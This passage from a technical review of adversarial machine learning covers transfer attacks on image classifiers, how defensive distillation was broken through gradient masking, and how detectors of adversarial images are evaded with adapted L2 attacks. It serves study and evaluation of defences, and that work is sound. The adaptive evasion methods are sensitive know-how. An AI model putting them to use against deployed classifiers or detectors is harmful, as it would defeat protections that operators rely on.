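| The same with momentum | untargeted | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| OPS | untargeted | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Logit | targeted | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Logit Margin | targeted | 56.5% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
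| CFM | targeted | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| L2T | targeted | 100% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

OPS and L2T compute gradients on transformed versions of the image, and CFM mixes features from other images into the network's intermediate layers. All three make it harder for the attack to rely on details of one network. (The figures of around 40% for the adversarially trained network probably consist mostly of photographs that it gets wrong anyway, since even very weak attacks score about the same.)

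Wang and colleagues' averages over 13 networks don't support their conclusion that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on the logits. Of the three attacks they put in the intermediate-feature group, CFM scored 37.7%, but the other two scored 13.3% and 11.6%, less than Logit's 14.8%.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also found that Logit, Logit Margin and similar attacks did worse than its own method when they used a ResNet-50 as the source model. Its own method uses CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The paper suggests that examples made on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, don't transfer to transformers because the two architectures differ too much.

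None of this work measures how well Carlini and Wagner's attack could transfer with a well-tuned κ at equal distortion. But a tester who relies on that attack alone could easily mistake poor transfer for a good defence, especially if the source and target networks have different architectures.

### Choosing κ

The right setting for measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example is κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used. Any larger value adds distance beyond what is needed to cross the decision boundary.

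To test transfer, try a range of values:

1. Train two undefended models, preferably with the same architecture as the defended one. Use one as the source and keep the other as a control.
2. Measure the lead that the source model gives the correct class on ordinary images. This shows what counts as a large lead for that model. Start at κ = 0 and go up in steps to well beyond the typical lead.
3. At each κ, record the success rate on the source model and the distortion. Save the examples as 8-bit images, without lossy compression, before running them on another model. If the models take different input sizes, crop or pad the images, because Su and colleagues found that resizing can greatly reduce transfer.
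4. Run the examples on both the control and the defended model, and count targeted and untargeted successes separately. If they don't fool the control, their failure against the defended model says little about the defence.
5. Stop when the source attack mostly fails or the changes become too large to count as small. If few examples have reached the control by then, switch to an attack built for transfer.

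A detector, which tries to flag manipulated images, should also be tested at a range of κ, because it may catch examples near the boundary and miss those farther beyond it. Each result in either test should include the distortion, since κ alone doesn't show how much the image changed.

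## Testing a defensively distilled network

Defensive distillation is a method of training a classifier so that attacks fail. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and tested it against JSMA, their own L0 attack. JSMA almost always succeeded against an ordinary MNIST network and almost never against a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner used the defence as the main test case for their attacks, and found that the distilled network still had adversarial examples, which were not much farther from the original inputs than those of an ordinary network.

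### The four steps of the defence

Distillation began as a way of compressing networks. A small network learns to imitate the probabilities that a large one outputs. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, because its purpose is robustness and not compression. Both networks have a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If one of two logits is 1.6 higher than the other, its class has a probability of 83% at T = 1 and 50.4% at T = 100.

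1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use this second network as the classifier.

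Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons why this should help. First, an ordinary label for the badly written 7 assigns all the probability to 7, which pushes the network towards overconfident answers. Soft labels also contain information about how similar the classes are, which should stop the network from fitting the training images too closely. Second, for given logits, raising T shrinks the derivative of every probability with respect to every pixel. They expected the network's weights to retain this low sensitivity after T was set back to 1, although they called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

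The training loss in step 3 is lowest when the second network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so a perfectly trained second network would have the same adversarial examples as the teacher. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the better behaviour they observed to real training being only approximate.

### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used JSMA to aim each image at all nine wrong classes. That made 900 attacks per network. An attack failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values. These are some of the success rates:

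| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The MNIST figure of 0.45% corresponds to four successes in 900. At T = 20, the defence slightly lowered accuracy on MNIST, from 99.51% to 99.05%, and slightly raised it on CIFAR-10, from 80.95% to 81.39%.

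In the row for T = 1, the second network still learns from soft labels, but the temperature has no effect. JSMA succeeded almost as often as before distillation on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the protection came from the temperature.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They reported a reduction by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and concluded that the network had become smoother around these images. However, they used 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of the gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ had probably been rounded to zero.

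Their estimate of robustness has a similar problem. They used JSMA to find the smallest change that alters the class, and by this measure distillation raised the robustness of the MNIST network from 1.55% of the pixels to as much as 14.08%. But JSMA could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. A figure so close to the limit suggests that JSMA was mostly failing, so it is weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial examples were.

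### Why the gradients vanish

Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients only if the logits stay the same, and training changes the logits. At T = 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network needs logits about 100 times larger to fit its labels equally well. This is why the distilled network that Carlini and Wagner measured had logits 83 times as large as an ordinary network's (a mean L1 norm of 482 against 5.8). Step 4 removes the division by 100 but leaves the logits large.

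The four-pixel image shows what happens next. Multiply all the classifier's logits by 100, so that the true class leads the target by

400x₁ + 200x₂ + 100x₃ + 100x₄ − 240

logits. With every pixel at 0.5 the lead is 160. At T = 100 the probabilities are the same as before, 83% and 17%. At T = 1 the target's probability is 1/(1 + e¹⁶⁰), or about e⁻¹⁶⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. A 32-bit number can't hold anything so small, so the computer stores zero. The derivative of this probability with respect to the first pixel is about 10⁻⁶⁷, which also becomes zero. The true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 as soon as its lead exceeds about 17 logits.

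Yet the lead is still zero at the same images as before, so the nearest adversarial examples remain at an L2 distance of 0.341 and an L∞ distance of 0.2. The smallest constant c that works in the L2 attack falls a hundredfold, from 0.145 to 0.00145. Carlini's default search still works without adjustment. It fails at 0.001, succeeds at 0.01 and, after trying seven more values, ends with a working c of 0.00149.

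An attack that follows the probabilities instead has no gradient at first, because the target's probability stays at zero in 32-bit arithmetic until the lead has fallen to about 104 logits. The attack would have to move more than a third of the way to the class boundary before it had a gradient to follow.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and others, introduced the name gradient masking for defences of this kind. An attacker can often use a smoother version of the same model to find the adversarial examples that such a defence hides. One warning sign is that an attack works better through a substitute model than directly. The paper reports this for a different defence, adversarial training. When the training used changes of size 0.15 and the attack used changes of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the attack through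 a substitute 38.54%.

### Which losses keep their gradient

Whether an attack survives the larger logits depends on its loss, and also on how the program computes that loss. The table shows the rescaled four-pixel classifier at the original image, in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Loss | Value | Derivative for the first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the true class | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy of the target, from rounded probabilities | infinite | undefined |
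| Cross-entropy of the target, directly from the logits | 160 | 400 |
| Logit margin | 160 | 400 |
| Cross-entropy of the target, after dividing the logits by 100 | 1.78 | 3.33 |

An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy of the true class, −log F(x)ₛ. Since F(x)ₛ rounds to 1, the loss and its gradient both come out as zero. Computing the loss more accurately doesn't help much, because the exact gradient is tiny.

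A targeted attack lowers −log F(x)ₜ instead, which equals log Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ) − Z(x)ₜ. If the program computes the second form, subtracting the largest logit from all of them first to avoid overflow, the result is 160 and the gradient is as large as that of the logit margin, so the attack can work. If the program rounds F(x)ₜ to zero before taking the logarithm, the loss is infinite. Many programs prevent this by replacing the zero with a small constant, but the gradient of a constant is zero, so the attack still can't make progress.

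Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, derive the difference from the standard formula for the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit i. This derivative is Pᵢ − yᵢ, where Pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the class that the loss refers to and 0 for the others. When the network is very confident, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0 for the true class and 0 − 1 = −1 for a target class.

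### How each earlier attack failed

According to Carlini and Wagner, none of the earlier attacks found adversarial examples on their distilled networks, but the attacks did not all fail for the same reason.

Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack failed on the distilled network because the gradient of its loss was zero almost everywhere. It worked again once Carlini and Wagner replaced that loss with the logit margin. They say that dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax would also have fixed it.

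**DeepFool** failed for the same reason, since it needs a gradient to find the nearest boundary. This is a problem only when it uses the probabilities. On the logits of the rescaled four-pixel image, it would divide a lead of 160 by a gradient of length 100√22 and get the same step as before, 0.341.

**JSMA-F**, the version that the defence's inventors used in their tests, fails because it relies on the gradients of the probabilities, which round to zero.

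Carlini and Wagner attribute JSMA-Z's failure to the way it chooses pixels, since it uses the gradients of the logits and so avoids the rounding problem. It rejects any pair of pixels that raises the sum of the non-target logits. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has practically no chance of being predicted, but that rise can make JSMA-Z reject a pair that would greatly raise the target's logit. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits T times larger.

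Carlini and Wagner's account of the flaw is convincing, but its last step is incomplete. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, so do all the effects that JSMA-Z compares. The effects keep the same signs and ranking, so JSMA-Z picks the same pixels. For JSMA-Z to fail, distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, for example by making those of very unlikely classes vary more. They don't report measuring this.

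The failure of the **fast gradient sign method** is the hardest to explain, because the method uses only the sign of the gradient and even a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be enough. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign and leaves the image unchanged. This fits a July 2016 result in which Papernot and McDaniel attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3 and found that distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

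Dividing the logits by T should then restore the attack. On the four-pixel image it does, because the division recovers the original classifier. But Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective even after the division, and say they cannot explain why. (They cite Papernot and McDaniel's July report here, but it doesn't mention dividing the logits.) Part of the explanation may be that the method takes only one step. Even on the undefended MNIST network, it had failed for 58% of randomly chosen targets, so a modest change in the shape of the boundary could have stopped many of the attacks that had succeeded.

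### The July 2016 attack

The first published break was a modified JSMA. Carlini and Wagner made three changes:

- They used the gradients of the softened probabilities F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T) in place of the gradients of the logits. The division by T keeps these gradients from vanishing, and the softmax gives each class a weight in proportion to its probability, so the hopeless classes no longer interfere.
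- They ranked pixels by the effect on the target minus the effect on the other classes, where JSMA multiplies the two.
- They changed one pixel at a time instead of searching through pairs, which was several hundred times faster and no less successful.

At each step, the attack picks the pixel p with the largest value of

2 · ∂F̂(x)ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂(x)ⱼ/∂xₚ

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero and the sum drops out of the formula. The attack therefore picks the pixel that most increases the target's softened probability.

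On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner give this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the correct figure is 4.6%. They also confirmed that the attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the lower success rate may not mean that distillation weakened the network. A fairer comparison is with the original JSMA, which succeeded 97% of the time on an ordinary network and changed about 32 pixels. By that standard, the distilled network was about as easy to attack as an undefended one.

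This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence under test. Papernot and colleagues had thought such an attack unlikely, writing in 2015 that it wasn't clear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could exploit it. An attacker can do so by dividing by T, which takes one extra operation. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who sees an attack fail against a new defence should find out why, since the cause may be superficial.

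### The three attacks on distilled networks

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner ran their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100. These attacks needed no adaptation, because they use the logit margin and search for c. They succeeded every time. Each cell shows the mean distance without distillation and then with it:

| Distance | Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
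|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The best-case L∞ figure of 0.002 for CIFAR-10 looks like a misprint. It would mean that distillation made the nearest class almost five times easier to reach, while the average and worst cases became about twice as hard. It is also too small for 8-bit images. The 20% or so of test images that the network already gets wrong need no change, but every other image needs a change of at least one level, or 0.0039, so the mean can't be below about 0.003. A value near 0.02 would fit the rest of the row.

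#### Did distillation add "almost no value"?

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". They describe their L0 and L2 attacks as slightly less effective against distilled networks and their L∞ attack as about equally effective. Their assessment is fair for MNIST, where the distances rose by 8% to 25%, but too strong for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance rose by 82%, the average L∞ distance rose by 77%, and the best-case L2 distance more than doubled.

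This increase gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can still make changes that people won't notice. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than three of its 256 levels. The average L∞ distance after distillation is about six levels.

The gain in robustness is also far smaller than the defence seemed to offer in 2015. Papernot and colleagues had reported that the number of input values an attacker must change rose by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10. In Carlini and Wagner's best case, which comes closest to that measure, the number of pixels an attacker must change rose by 18% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10.

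Part of the increase on CIFAR-10 may not be real. The distances are upper bounds, and the search may have done worse on the distilled network. Two networks trained separately can also differ by chance, and the table doesn't show how much the distances vary between training runs. Separating these explanations would require training each network several times and running several attacks on each result.

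#### Temperature and distance

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their version of JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as JSMA had in 2015. The mean distance to the adversarial examples that their L2 attack found was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures therefore made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images.

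The experiment tests only the temperature, not distillation as a whole. Every network learned from soft labels, even the one at T = 1, so a small benefit from them would appear at every temperature and leave the correlation at zero. The experiment also used only MNIST, so it can't explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10.

#### Transfer from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. The transfer rate reached 100% at a confidence of κ = 40, compared with κ ≈ 20 between two ordinary networks.

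This difference probably arose because the distilled network's class boundaries were somewhat farther away or in slightly different places, which would fit the modest increase in distance on MNIST. The distilled network's large logits can't explain it, because κ refers to the logits of the source network, which was an ordinary one in both experiments.

### The replies

Papernot and McDaniel's report on the fast gradient sign method, dated 19 July 2016, presents its result as further evidence for the defence. It doesn't mention the first break, which came the same month.

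By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel had changed their position. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they accept that attackers can evade the original defence, both by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended model and by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They give gradient masking as the reason the optimisation attacks work where others fail.

They also propose a new version, which no longer raises the temperature:

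1. Train a first network as usual, at T = 1.
2. Run it 20 times on each training image, each time with a different random selection of its neurons switched off. Measure how much the logits vary between runs, and take this as the network's uncertainty about the image.
3. Give each image a new label. Most of the probability goes to the correct class, and a share that grows with the uncertainty goes to an extra "outlier" class.
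4. Train a second network on these labels, also at T = 1, with an additional term in the loss that concerns the correct class's lead in logits. (As printed, the term would reward a wrong class for leading by more than 40 logits, so its sign is probably a mistake.)

An adversarial example fails against this network if the network assigns it the original class or the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel tested the network on MNIST, where its accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network with the same amount of training. The network stopped a large fraction of the gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 length below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when its confidence κ was between 2 and 2.5.

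Attacks through substitute models did about as well as direct ones, which is an improvement on the original defence and suggests less gradient masking. But Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary. The gap between κ = 2 and κ = 2.5 also means the network still had adversarial examples that an attacker could find with a direct attack, just by trying several values of κ.

### Simpler attacks also work

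Katzir and Elovici dispute the common view that Carlini and Wagner's attack defeats defensive distillation because of its sophistication. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, distilled it at T = 30, and tried several attacks. The untargeted fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and JSMA all failed. The targeted versions of the two gradient sign methods succeeded, as did Carlini and Wagner's attack. Katzir and Elovici credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with observing the same difference earlier.

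The four-pixel example agrees with them. When the target's cross-entropy is computed from the logits, a single gradient sign step slightly larger than 0.2 succeeds at any logit scale. But the result conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's report that every earlier attack failed, because their gradient sign method was also targeted. The two groups may have computed the loss differently, one from logits and the other from rounded probabilities. The tasks also differed, and a choice between two digits is easier to attack in one step than a choice among ten.

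Katzir and Elovici also found that the second network is unnecessary. They trained a single network at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1, and got the same accuracy and resistance to attacks as with the full procedure on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the view that the apparent protection came from the change of temperature and that the soft labels contributed little.

One paper's claim to have proved that defensive distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks is too strong, because the proof covers only attacks that use the cross-entropy of the true class. The paper's own two-digit experiment contradicts the claim, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner's best-case results contradict it for the same reason.

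The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), gives independent evidence because it uses only the class that the network outputs, not gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise. Then it takes small random steps towards the original image and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified. Rounding the probabilities doesn't affect this attack as long as the network still outputs the right label for each image. Brendel and colleagues report that the attack breaks defensive distillation.

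The Boundary Attack is also reasonably strong. Brendel and colleagues compared it with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on undefended networks of the same design as in 2016. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, the median distance, converted to plain L2, was 1.68 for the Boundary Attack and 1.31 for Carlini and Wagner's. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 0.13 and 0.15, respectively.

Katzir and Elovici argue more broadly that no defence can block targeted attacks without also destroying the network's ability to learn, because training needs the gradient Pᵢ − yᵢ to correct mistakes and targeted attacks use the same gradient. Their argument assumes that a defence must remove this gradient, but a defence could instead leave it intact and move the class boundaries farther from the images. On the original four-pixel classifier, lowering the constant 2.4 to 1.4 leaves every derivative of the logits unchanged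 but increases the distance to the nearest L2 adversarial example from 0.341 to 0.554.

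## Testing a classifier that has a detector

Defensive distillation aimed to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly. After that defence and others like it failed, some researchers turned to a goal that looked easier, which was to detect manipulated images and refuse to classify them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these proposals from seven papers. Two failed against the ordinary L2 attack. The other eight failed, to varying degrees, once Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each defence.

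### True and false positives

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, describes the usual arrangement, in which the defender trains the detector on clean data, attacked data or both, and the deployed system then checks every input and rejects the ones it flags. Rejecting an input can mean passing it to a person. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) give the example of a face recognition system that requests human help when it detects a possible attack.

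The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both. Accuracy combines the two rates, so very different detectors can have the same accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags 20% of the adversarial images and no clean ones is 60% accurate. A detector that flags 95% of the adversarial images and 75% of the clean ones is also 60% accurate, but it flags too many clean images to be usable.

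False positives matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 images out of 10,000 are adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. It flags 81 adversarial images and 2,772 clean ones, so fewer than 3% of the images it flags are adversarial.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, explain it as the probability that an adversarial image gets a higher score than a clean one. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 10% of clean images score above every adversarial image and the other 90% score below them all, the AUROC is 90%, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector catches no adversarial images.

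A detector can also repeatedly mistake the same clean inputs for adversarial ones. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector network for particle physics, trained on simulated collisions. The detector flagged some clean events as adversarial too consistently for random variation in training to explain. On real collision data, it accepted only about 80% of clean events at high thresholds.

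### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- The unaware attacker doesn't know that there is a detector, and attacks the classifier as if it stood alone.
- The fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and looks for one image that fools both the classifier and the detector.
- The partly informed attacker knows what type of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

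Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues, but the 2013 paper they cite, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, has only two scenarios, perfect knowledge and limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner added the unaware attacker, which is useful because most of the detectors' inventors had tested against little else.

Is full knowledge a fair assumption? Metzen and colleagues point out that it asks more of an attacker than knowledge of the classifier does, since a system often has to show its users the classifier's answers but can keep the detector's output to itself. The usual reply is that the fully informed attacker serves as a reference point. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, concedes that attackers rarely know the trained parameters, but values the scenario because it gives an upper bound on the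 damage. (With a real attack algorithm, this holds only as far as the algorithm finds the best attack.)

Testing against a partly informed attacker measures how much protection secrecy adds. To simulate this attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one detector on each half, attacked the first with full knowledge of it, and tested the resulting images on the second. This test is worth running only if the unaware attacker fails and the fully informed one succeeds.

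### Three ways to adapt the L2 attack

The four-pixel image has every pixel at 0.5, and its nearest L2 adversarial example is (0.209, 0.355, 0.427, 0.427), at a distance of 0.341. Suppose the classifier also has a detector that flags any image whose second pixel is more than 0.1 brighter than its first. The detector accepts the original image and flags the adversarial example, where the difference is 0.145, so it catches an attacker who doesn't know about it.

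A fully informed attacker looks for the nearest image in which the target ties with the true class and the second pixel is at most 0.1 brighter than the first. That image is (0.225, 0.325, 0.425, 0.425), at a distance of 0.343. The detector therefore raises the distance by about half a percent.

#### One function with an extra class

With real networks, the attacker needs a loss that covers both conditions and suits gradient descent. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z(x), and the detector has a single logit D(x), which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combine them into one function G with N + 1 outputs:

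- G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes
- G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class, "adversarial"

If the detector flags the image, D(x) + 1 is greater than 1 and the extra class scores higher than all the others. If it doesn't, G gives the same answer as the classifier. The attacker runs the L2 attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. The attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class, including the extra one, so any successful image fools both the classifier and the detector.

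Carlini and Wagner built the combined function G from logits and kept it mostly linear so that its scale would stay steady, because a single constant c must balance it against the distance throughout the search. If they had used the detector's probability, the gradient would have almost vanished whenever the detector was confident.

The formula also assumes that the highest logit is positive, which they don't mention. With class logits of 5 and 3.4 and a detector logit of 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 and correctly wins. Subtracting 7 from both class logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but makes the highest logit −2. The extra class then gets 1.5 × (−2) = −3 and loses, although the detector has flagged the image. With a detector logit of −0.5, the extra class gets −1 and wins, although the detector has accepted the image. Using maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ + D(x) for the extra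 class avoids the problem, because its lead over the top class is then D(x) whatever the sign of the logits. The attacker may have to multiply D by a constant to bring it to a scale similar to that of the logits.

#### A penalty for detection

The attacker can instead keep the original objective and add a second term:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (f(x′) + p(x′))

Here f is the usual logit-margin loss, and p is positive while the detector flags x′ and zero otherwise. This suits a detector that compares a statistic with a threshold. The attacker can also work in two phases, first finding an ordinary adversarial example and then starting from it to optimize the full objective. Each phase can have its own c.

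#### An average over random networks

Some defences add randomness, so that the network differs slightly each time it runs. The attacker can draw K fixed versions of the network, with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and minimise the sum of their losses. An image that reaches the target class in all K versions will probably do so in a new one. (Carlini and Wagner call this an average but print a sum. The two differ by the factor K, which c absorbs.)

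### Detectors that are neural networks

The most direct approach is to train a network to recognise adversarial examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) build the detector into the classifier. They train an ordinary classifier with N classes, make an adversarial example from every training image, label these examples N + 1, and train a second network on both the clean and adversarial images. In their own tests, which included the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, the second network detected over 80% of adversarial examples on two of three datasets. On the third it detected few, but attackers had to make changes 150% larger.

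Carlini and Wagner trained this defence on examples from their L2 attack. On MNIST it flagged 98.5% of the unaware attacker's new L2 examples and classified half of the rest correctly. The fully informed attacker didn't need a new loss, because the "adversarial" class is one of the defended network's logits and the ordinary L2 attack already has to make another logit larger. This attack succeeded every time, and the mean distance rose 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

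In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. They reported that this detector was over 99% accurate and resisted a second round of attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, it caught 98% of the unaware attacker's examples. With the combined function G, the fully informed attacker again succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 2.31, 13% higher than for the undefended network.

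Neither method protected CIFAR-10, though the papers had not claimed this. The detectors caught 70% of the unaware attacker's examples only by also flagging 40% of clean images. The fully informed attacker's examples were less than 5% farther from the original images than without the defense.

Secrecy did little to strengthen the added-class detector. On MNIST, the partly informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. The fully informed attacker needed only 2.26, but most of the difference comes from attacking an unseen network. The same transfer attack on an undefended network needed a distance of 5.1, so the detector increased the distance by only 4%.

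#### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images, froze its weights and attached a small network to an inner layer as a detector. They made one adversarial example for each training image and trained the detector to distinguish the adversarial examples from the original images. On balanced test sets, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that had cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

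They also built an informed attack. Each step adds two gradient signs, one that pushes the classifier toward an error and one that lowers the detector's score, weighted 1 − σ and σ. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, detection fell close to chance while the classifier was right less than 30% of the time. They then trained a hardened detector against this attack, drawing a new σ at random for each use, and the detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

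Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the plain detector caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the unaware attacker's L2 examples, their best version caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images, an accuracy of about 77% on a balanced set. That accuracy isn't far below what the detector's inventors had reported for their stronger attacks. The fully informed attacker, using G, defeated the detector completely and raised the mean distance only from 0.169 to 0.227. If a distance of 0.227 is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each colour value changes by about one of its 256 levels.

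Carlini and Wagner don't report testing the hardened detector, so their result applies only to the unhardened version, which its inventors had already shown to be weak. The hardened version had been tested only against the attack it was trained on, and its accuracy of just above 70% still left many errors. It would probably have failed too, but their experiment doesn't show that.

Their 81% also depends on how well they trained the detector, and they found training it very difficult. Metzen and colleagues had the same trouble. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, a detector trained on the weakest L2 changes they tried did no better than chance, while one trained on changes three times as large detected the weakest ones with 78% accuracy. Adversarial images may therefore be detectable even if a detector fails in training, just as a classifier may not be robust even if an attack on it fails.

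Carlini and Wagner report that 84% of the partly informed attacker's low-confidence examples fooled a second detector, as did 98% of the high-confidence ones, at a 28% greater distance. They label these figures as MNIST results, probably by mistake, since the defence was built for CIFAR-10 and all their other results for it are on CIFAR-10.

### Detectors based on principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. An image is a sum of these directions, called components, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The early components describe large patterns, and natural images hardly vary along the late ones.

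Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on the late principal components. Their detector divides each coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images, then flags the image if the variance of the late coefficients (from the 700th onwards for MNIST) is too high. On MNIST, the detector's AUROC was 100% for both attacks they tried. Every fast gradient sign example lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the mean of the clean images.

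They also tried to evade their own detector by adding terms to the loss that kept the variance within one standard deviation of normal. The search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

#### The border pixels of MNIST

A gap of 10 billion standard deviations is suspicious, and Carlini and Wagner looked for its cause. The creators of MNIST placed smaller pictures of digits in the middle of a 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly 0. Principal component analysis puts these pixels into the last components because they barely vary. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.

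Dividing by such a small spread greatly magnifies any change. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the total for 784 pixels is at most 196. Each of the last 74 components then has a standard deviation below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If a border pixel is 0 in every training image, raising it by one 8-bit level, 0.0039, moves the image by more than 200 billion standard deviations. An ordinary attack changes border pixels slightly because no constraint prevents it, and the detector measured only these changes.

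An attacker can avoid the signal by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first k components, which kept all later coefficients the same, and the detector missed the resulting images. Adversarial digits with normal late coefficients therefore exist, although Hendrycks and Gimpel's search had found none. Their search probably failed because each step changed some border pixels, and even the smallest change exceeded the limit they had set.

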